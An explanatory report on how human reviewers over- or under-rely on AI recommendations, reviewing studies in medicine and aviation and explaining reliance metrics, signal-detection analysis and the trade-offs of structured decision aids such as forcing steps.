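# Structured Decision Aids and Human Overreliance on AI Recommendations

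## Overreliance, automation bias and what a structured aid is meant to change

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's recommendation before making a decision. For example, a radiologist confirms or changes the category that software assigns to a mammogram, and a loan officer accepts or overrules a credit score. This review catches errors only when the person rejects wrong recommendations, and experiments since the early 1990s have found that people often accept them. One proposed remedy is a structured decision aid, which is a fixed procedure, form or prompt that sets which steps a person takes, or which evidence they consider, before deciding.

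In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. Every physician had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors, known as seeded errors, in three of the six cases.

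Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the group with unmodified advice and 73.3% in the group with seeded errors, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the seeded cases was about 28 points. Some physicians may never have seen an error, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

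Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that this result can't show whether AI training works, because everyone had taken the course and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The course may have halved the harm or had no effect. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Other evidence suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

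According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) used an answer form that asked for three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and up to three next steps. This structure is fairly demanding and close to what some designers of aids recommend, yet the seeded errors still got through. Because both groups filled in the same form, nobody knows how many errors it stopped.

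### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means giving the AI's answer as one's final answer when it is wrong. For example, a physician overrelies by recording a wrong diagnosis that researchers planted in the AI's advice. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers calculate the overreliance rate only over cases where the AI was wrong, and the underreliance rate only over cases where it was right.

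Underreliance gets less attention, but it can also lead to worse decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians rejecting correct suggestions could explain much of the shortfall, as could poor prompts, but the trial did not measure which was responsible. There is also a separate literature on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them.

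Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. Overreliance is an outcome that anyone with the right answers can count. Automation bias is one explanation for it, and applies only when there was something to check. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give the example of a pilot who follows a navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly contradict it. A second pilot who follows the same wrong instruction with no contrary evidence available makes the same error without the bias. The paper also excludes people whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to verify anything. A prompt or checklist will not help people in that position, such as a reviewer who has four seconds per case.

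### Errors of commission and errors of omission

The research began in aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue although other information might contradict it, as when pilots in a simulator shut down a healthy engine on the advice of an automated checklist. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no cue came, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter is in plain view. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on a follow-up by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, who put 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Students with an automated aid had a lower response rate than those who had only the instruments.

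*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment on errors of commission with AI that most later work cites. In it, 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

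| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. The inexperienced readers were also the most inclined to follow a suggestion that overstated the category, a mistake that could send healthy women for further tests. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers had no readings without AI to compare against, so the table, like the physician trial, doesn't show how these readers would have scored on their own. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems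 in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

Sánchez describes a comparable experiment on omission, a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The 32-point fall is large enough to take seriously, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately stocked it with AI errors.

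Designers of a structured aid have to decide what it does when the AI makes no recommendation. A question that appears only with a recommendation will never appear on a scan the AI didn't flag. To protect against errors of omission, the aid has to apply to every case, for instance by having the reader complete a search on every scan.

### Saving effort and trusting too much

Researchers have explained automation bias in two ways, as saving effort and as misplaced faith in machines. In the effort account, which Mosier and Skitka developed, people follow the cue they are given instead of doing the work of checking. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the cognitive-heuristic account (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak relation between believing that computers are superior and making errors of commission, which is some evidence against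 the misplaced-faith account. They also found that people held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. This fits the effort account well, because accountability gives people a reason to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which also fits the effort account.

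The other explanation is overtrust, which means people credit the system with more reliability than it has. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants initially expected an automated aid to perform far better than a human one. The researchers also told participants that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, and then explained why it might err, which raised their trust in the aid.

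The evidence conflicts on whether people trust AI in particular or advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar degree either way. In a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, the label made a large difference. Among participants who had judged another player "very likely" to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Both results may well be sound, since making a diagnosis and playing a game with strangers are different tasks.

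Saving effort and overtrust can also both affect the same person, and which one dominates seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. In earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, where participants had the contrary information right in front of them, belief in computers strongly predicted whether they followed a wrong recommendation. Skitka thought that attention and effort become the deciding factors when the information is harder to obtain.

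### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias, which is useful for judging aids. A person shows weak automation bias when they follow the cue without consulting available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they have paid attention to that evidence and follow the cue anyway.

Their example of the weak form is a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

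Rosbach and colleagues examined a strong form of overreliance in 2025, when they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one the other 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger.

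A sceptic could object that this isn't bias. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has had good experience with the system may be reasonable to defer to it, and Rosbach and colleagues did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, regardless of how the user feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still defers to it about a gig worker because it has usually been right. That officer does seem biased, but because he knows of a specific flaw, and nothing suggests that the pathologists knew of one. The balance of 38 harmful switches against 29 helpful ones could also be due to chance. The trust game is better evidence for strong automation bias, because its participants had already judged the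 other player unlikely to cooperate before they received the advice.

Some people look at contrary evidence without taking it in. A researcher who records only where people looked can't distinguish them from those who weighed the evidence and dismissed it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who acknowledged that few experiments could separate the two groups.

The distinction matters because an aid can reduce weak automation bias and have no effect on the strong form. In a case adapted from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a nodule on a lung scan as benign, but the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked for years, both of which ordinarily call for follow-up. The hospital adds a prompt to check the nodule's edges and the patient's smoking history before accepting a benign result. One radiologist was about to accept the result without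 checking either. Because of the prompt, she notices two warning signs she would have missed, and she may well order the follow-up. Her colleague had noticed both signs before the prompt appeared and meant to discharge the patient anyway, because he thinks the software reads nodules better than he does. The prompt gives him no new information, so he needs a reason to trust the software less on this scan, such as a poor record on nodules with spiky edges.

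### What a structured aid can change

Structured aids differ in what they change about a decision, and they fall into roughly four groups.

Some aids require the reviewer to record an answer before seeing the AI's, or to wait for a set time before accepting it. In this report, such a required action or delay is called a forcing step, known in the research literature as a "cognitive forcing function". It is meant to make the reviewer do the work that the cue would otherwise replace, so it most directly targets the cause of overreliance proposed by the effort account. The pathologists had independent assessments to compare with the AI's and still abandoned 38 correct ones, which is a reason not to expect too much from forcing steps.

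Checklists and verification steps change the evidence examined. The prompt about the lung nodule belongs here, and weak automation bias is its natural target.

A third group of aids changes which arguments the user considers. Challenge questions prompt the user to consider why the recommendation might be wrong or what else could explain the findings. Jovchevski and colleagues favour a Reflection Machine, software that poses such questions and leaves the user to answer them. They concede that compulsory reflection can become a formality, and hope that follow-up questions adapted to the user's replies will prevent this. Their case is largely philosophical, with little experimental evidence so far.

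The remaining aids change what the person knows about the AI's reliability. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, mentions showing radiologists how confident the system is in each output. Warnings about likely errors work on the same principle, and the physician group from the 2025 trial has since tested behavioural nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a related aid called a defeater, a built-in signal that an output may be flawed. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or processing behind the output, while a rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer. They think rebutting defeaters are the better remedy for automation bias. However, undercutting defeaters seem better for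 strong automation bias, because the second radiologist already has the rebutting evidence but does not doubt the software.

Any of these aids can backfire by making people warier of all recommendations, including correct ones. A reviewer who rejects more of them indiscriminately will overrely less but underrely more, and if the system is usually right, the added underreliance can easily outweigh the reduction in overreliance.

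Structured risk instruments, an older kind of aid, are standard lists of risk factors that evaluators in forensic psychology use to judge how likely a person is to offend or be violent. They set which evidence an evaluator considers, and some also set how the items are combined into a score, but the evaluator's own attitudes may still affect the ratings and the final decision.

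## How reliance and the effect of an aid are measured

An aid can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, so a researcher who wants to know whether decisions improve overall has to measure both effects and know how often the AI is right.

### The four-cell table

For each case, the researcher notes whether the AI's recommendation was right and whether the person's final answer followed it.

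| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The overreliance rate is its cell's share of the bottom row, and the underreliance rate is its cell's share of the top row. Accuracy combines the two rows, weighted by how often each occurs. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then in a task with two possible answers:

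accuracy = p × (share of right recommendations followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong recommendations rejected)

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, reported results for all four cells in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high. The AI was right in exactly 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation.

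| Share of all cases | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person follows | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| AI right, person rejects | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| AI wrong, person follows | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| AI wrong, person rejects | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The second group, which saw the fuller display, was more accurate than the first (66.9% against 61.8%) but also had a higher overreliance rate (64.6% against 56.2%). Its members followed the AI more often, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. They would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

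Published overreliance rates don't always use the same denominator, so a reader can't compare rates from two studies without checking what each one divided by. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lists a formula that counts the correct first answers people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, then divides by the number of cases where person and AI initially disagreed. That rate falls when the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if people are still as likely to accept each mistake.

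### Recording a judgement before and after the advice

Mishra and colleagues used a one-step design, in which participants see the case and the recommendation together and answer once. When a participant in such a study gives the AI's wrong answer, researchers cannot tell whether the recommendation led them away from a right answer or they would have made the same mistake alone. In a two-step design, participants answer both before and after seeing the recommendation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included a design with two or more steps and four included a one-step design.

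People's first answers, recorded before they see the AI's recommendation, show who switched and in which direction. Suppose people end with the AI's answer on 70 of 100 wrong recommendations. The overreliance rate is 70% whatever their first answers were. But if they had already given the same wrong answer in 40 of those cases, the advice caused only 30 of the errors.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measure on this distinction. It has two parts, whose definitions *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

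- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person ended with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

There are eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The table below, adapted from Raees and Papangelis, compares the usual definitions, which are based only on the final answer, with the measure that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

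| First answer | AI | Final answer | Usual definitions | RAIR and RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Lowers RSR |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
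| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. On these figures, people's main fault is ignoring good advice.

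Under the usual definitions, the main fault seems instead to be accepting bad advice, but most of this "overreliance" consists of mistakes that people had already made on their own. The AI was right in 77% of cases and wrongly disagreed with the person in about 13%, so both were wrong in roughly 10%. If people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, the overreliance rate is about 55% and the underreliance rate is about 18%.

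The two figures are useful for different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how many of the software's errors reach patients should look at final answers, because a mistake the person would have made anyway harms the patient as much as one the advice caused. A researcher who wants to know how the advice affected people's judgement needs the first answers.

Two-step designs complicate tests of aids because requiring a first answer is itself a forcing step. If both groups in a trial answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, the comparison group is already using an aid, and the trial measures only what the new aid adds to it. A one-step comparison group avoids this problem, but researchers can't tell who in that group changed their mind after seeing the recommendation.

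### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than working out when they followed it. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and the two don't always match. Someone may distrust a system but use it because they have no practical alternative, or trust it because it tends to agree with them.

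In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on the AI correlated moderately with following its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for only about 18% of the variation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a study in which people choosing a car found a search tool built on a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. They conclude that neither satisfaction nor self-reported confidence can be used as a measure of appropriate reliance.

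Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people follow an AI would not measure the main thing, which is whether they accept its right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and two reviewers each accept 80 recommendations. The first accepts the 80 right ones, while the second accepts all 20 wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. In a task with two possible answers, the first reviewer scores 100% and the second 60%, although they followed the AI equally often and might well report equal trust in it.

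Questionnaires can still help explain a result. An aid that reveals the AI's record on a certain kind of case should lower people's trust in the AI on those cases. If questionnaires show no change in trust, the aid probably isn't working as its designers intended. Blanchard and colleagues recommend using behaviour, such as opening a source or revising an answer, to tell whether people checked anything.

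### When less overreliance means worse decisions

Some interventions reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives forcing steps as an example. The size of that increase matters. In an invented but realistic case, a task has two possible answers and all errors are equally serious. Without an aid, people follow 98% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones. With it, they follow 89% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, so the aid cuts the overreliance rate by more than half.

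| AI is right in | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| 90% of cases | 91.2% | 87.1% |

Per 1,000 cases, an AI that is right 60% of the time makes 400 wrong recommendations and 600 right ones. The aid stops people from accepting 160 of the wrong ones and makes them reject an extra 54 right ones, for a net gain of 106 correct decisions. When the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes only 100 wrong recommendations. The aid then stops 40 errors and causes 81, for a net loss of 41 correct decisions. People with the aid do worse than the 90% accuracy they would get by accepting every recommendation without review.

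The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let a be the fall in the overreliance rate and b the rise in the underreliance rate. The fall helps only in the (1 − p) share of cases where the AI is wrong, and the rise does harm only in the p share where it is right. So:

net gain in accuracy = (1 − p)a − pb

This is positive when (1 − p)a is greater than pb. Rearranged, the aid helps only if

p < a / (a + b)

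In the example, a is 0.40 and b is 0.09, so the break-even point is 0.40 / 0.49, or about 82%. The aid improves decisions if the AI is right less often than this and makes them worse if it is right more often.

Equivalently, overreliance has to fall by at least p / (1 − p) percentage points for each point that underreliance rises. That is 1.5 points for an AI that is right 60% of the time, three points at 75% and nine at 90%. Mishra and colleagues use the same trade-off when they plot their groups on a chart with lines of constant accuracy, whose slope is −3 because their AI was right 75% of the time. The rule also applies in reverse to displays that make people follow the AI more. By their figures, the separate verdicts and explanations would raise accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 47% of the time.

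The break-even AI accuracy is sensitive to b, the rise in underreliance, which is hard to estimate because it tends to be small. If the true rise were 5 points instead of 9, the aid would help up to an AI accuracy of 89%. If it were 13 points, the aid would help only up to about 75%. A trial that measured overreliance carefully but underreliance only roughly would leave open the more important question of whether the aid improves decisions overall.

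The rule also assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a right answer, which holds only when there are two options. A radiologist choosing among several BI-RADS categories can reject one wrong category and pick another. If people find the right answer for only half of the errors the aid leads them to reject, the benefit halves and the break-even point in the example drops from 82% to about 69%.

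A further assumption is that the rates at which people follow right and wrong recommendations don't depend on the AI's accuracy. People may check less carefully as a system improves, which would change both a and b. Results from a trial with many seeded errors may therefore not hold in a clinic where errors are rare. An aid that suited one version of the AI may also do harm with the next, which is a reason to re-examine it whenever the AI is upgraded.

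### Separating better discrimination from general reluctance

An aid can lower the overreliance rate by helping people recognise wrong recommendations or by making them reluctant to accept any recommendation. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two effects.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer accepts whatever looks sound enough to pass a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. Berger and colleagues call following a right recommendation a hit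 and following a wrong one a false alarm. If H and FA are the rates of each, the formulas, which appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2.05. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A negative c means the reviewer accepts recommendations readily, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to accept them.

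In the worked example, the aid raises d′ from about 1.53 to 1.75, so people become slightly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The larger change is in the criterion, which moves from about −1.29 to −0.35 as people become less willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. If only the criterion had changed, people would have followed about 87% of right recommendations and 34% of wrong ones. Greater reluctance alone would therefore have produced 36 of the 40 points by which overreliance fell.

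Suppose the aid had improved only discrimination and left the criterion at −1.29. People would have followed about 98.5% of right recommendations and 66% of wrong ones. Overreliance would barely have fallen, but both rates would have improved, so the aid would have helped at every level of AI accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would have risen from 91.2% to 92.0%. A researcher who looked only at the overreliance rate would rank this aid far below the one in the example, although it is clearly better with the 90% system.

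The best threshold for accepting a recommendation depends on the AI, so reluctance isn't always a fault. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate this threshold from how common the signal is (here, how often the AI is right), the person's sensitivity (d′), and how good or bad each outcome is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by d′, where p is how often the AI is right. For people using the aid, whose d′ is 1.75, this comes to about −0.23 when the AI is right 60% of the time and −1.25 when it is right 90% of the time. People's actual threshold is close to −0.23 with the aid, and was already close to −1.25 without it.

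The used-car experiment shows a change in the opposite direction. Calculated from the group averages, the criterion moved from about −0.31 with the overall verdict to −0.56 with the fuller display, while d′ was very low with both, at about 0.31 and 0.38. Schoeffer and colleagues had described this possibility in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, noting that following an AI more often can raise accuracy even if people get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also point out that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount, one by making people follow the AI more often and the other by making them follow it less.

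Small changes in d′ deserve caution because a tiny difference in a rate near 0% or 100% makes a large difference in z. If people without the aid had followed 99% of correct recommendations instead of 98%, their d′ would have been about 1.80, and the aid would seem to have made discrimination worse. A change that small would not overturn the finding that overreliance fell.

A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z-score, so researchers adjust it. One common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies it to people trying to spot AI teammates. With this correction, a reviewer who accepts 12 of 12 wrong recommendations has a rate of 12.5/13, or 96%, while one who accepts three of three has a rate of 3.5/4, or 88%. The second reviewer's rate is lower only because they saw fewer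 wrong recommendations.

### What counts as ideal reliance

Under the usual definitions, the ideal reviewer has overreliance and underreliance rates of zero. For Schemmer and colleagues, the ideal is a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. To meet either standard, a person must be right whenever the AI is wrong and defer to it whenever it is right, which nobody can do reliably with the information available at the time. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, acknowledge that a perfect score is hard to reach and suggest asking whether the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

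In 2023, Fok and Weld distinguished between grading the outcome of a person's reliance on AI and grading the strategy behind it. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time might be unsure and follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but hit one of its rare mistakes. An outcome measure would count this as overreliance, even though following the AI was sensible because it was far more likely to be right. Grading the strategy seems the correct way to judge the person, but the outcome measure is still needed to count the errors that get through.

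Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the strategic view into a measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare people's scores with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational chooser who sees the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to score well. The difference between the two is the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add to the baseline score.

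In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases in a task with two possible answers. The AI is right in 45 of the 50 cases with a clear image and in 15 of the 50 with a blurred one. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers and always following the person gives 40, so the baseline is 60. The rational chooser follows the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones, which gives 45 + 35, or 80 right answers.

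A real reviewer might follow the AI on 40 of the clear images and 30 of the blurred ones, 70 in all, and score 60 on average. The rational chooser would have followed it 50 times. Someone who followed it 70 times but chose the best 70 cases would score 72. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the rational chooser's 80 and this 72 reliance loss, because it comes from following the AI too often. The gap between 72 and 60 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. These losses are 40% and 60% of the 20 points that were available. An aid that only made this reviewer follow the AI less often could recover at most the reliance loss.

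The rational reviewer in this example still accepts 5 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 correct ones. By the usual definitions, these are cases of overreliance and underreliance, even though nobody with the same information could do better.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions, separating how often people followed the AI from which questions they followed it on. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational chooser gained almost nothing from their opinions, and no aid could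 have made human review worthwhile.

The benchmark is harder to calculate than the simpler rates. If every case is a different piece of text, the data show only one outcome for each, and the calculation can treat the rational chooser as if it knew the answers in advance, which would exaggerate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this optimistic version in their main analysis but report that their conclusions held with a more cautious version that groups similar cases.

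RAIR and RSR are easier to compute, but they often don't show whether an aid helped overall. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more open to correct advice than explanations that highlighted features (a higher RAIR), but less able to resist wrong advice than no explanation at all (a lower RSR). Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each situation arises and how serious each mistake is, which neither measure includes.

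The most useful minimum to report when testing an aid is the full four-cell table for each group and the AI's accuracy. Readers can then calculate the break-even point for their own systems. Participants' first answers and a rational benchmark help explain the result, but they can't replace the table.

### Unequal costs

The worked example treated all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation costs k times as much as rejecting a right one. The benefit of the aid is then multiplied by k, and it helps only if

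p < ka / (ka + b)

If k is 5, the break-even point in the example rises from 82% to about 96%, so the aid is worth using with the AI that is right 90% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, the aid still causes 81 errors and stops only 40, but each error it stops is five times as serious as each one it causes. With that AI, the aid is worth using whenever k is above about 2. If rejecting good advice is the more serious mistake, k is below 1 and the break-even point falls. When k is one fifth, the aid helps only if the AI is right less than about 47% of the time.

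In many settings a single value of k isn't enough, because the cost of a mistake depends on what the AI recommended. Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When software reports a cancer, a reviewer who wrongly accepts causes a false alarm, and one who wrongly rejects misses a cancer. When the software clears a scan, wrongly accepting misses a cancer and wrongly rejecting causes a false alarm. With the follow rates from the example, the aid helps on reported cancers only if fewer than about 31% of those reports are right, but it helps on cleared scans if fewer than about 98% are right. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using signal detection theory, where the person's best policy uses two thresholds, one for cases the system flags and one for cases it doesn't. An aid that adds the same amount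 of caution to every recommendation can't implement that policy.

Even for scans the AI has cleared, its accuracy can matter more than how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If one in 200 cleared scans contains a cancer, 1,000 cleared scans contain five cancers. Using the aid would catch two more of these and send about 90 more healthy people for further tests. It would therefore be worth using only if a missed cancer were at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

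## Steps that delay or withhold the AI's recommendation

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation as soon as they open a case may never form their own opinion. Some forcing steps try to prevent this by changing when or whether the recommendation appears. These steps follow three basic designs.

In a decide-first design, the reviewer studies the case, records an answer, sees the AI's recommendation, and then keeps or changes the answer. This order is meant to weaken anchoring, the tendency of people's judgement to be pulled toward the first answer they see. It also requires some effort on every case, because the reviewer has to enter something before continuing. If the recommendation differs from the reviewer's answer, the reviewer has a reason to read the AI's explanation.

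In a waiting design, the recommendation appears after a fixed delay. Designers hope that the reviewer will form a tentative answer in the meantime and check the AI's explanation against it. But the design doesn't require this, and a reviewer who spends the delay on something else is as exposed to anchoring as they would be without it.

In an on-request design, the reviewer sees the case and a button, and the recommendation appears only if they press it. The recommendation can't anchor reviewers who never press the button. The design also avoids reactance, the resistance people can feel towards advice they didn't ask for. But reviewers decide how much effort to make, and they can press the button immediately.

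### From medicine to AI advice

Forcing steps came to AI research from medicine, where hospitals used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a physician's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI recommendations. They argued that people rarely evaluate each recommendation and instead settle on a general rule about whether to follow the system. This would explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine its content.

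In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from about ten options. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing a different, low-carbohydrate one.

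Each participant worked under two of six conditions, chosen at random. Two of the six showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Three used the forcing steps described above, with a 30-second delay in the waiting design. The sixth had no AI. The table combines the conditions of each type.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
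|---|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

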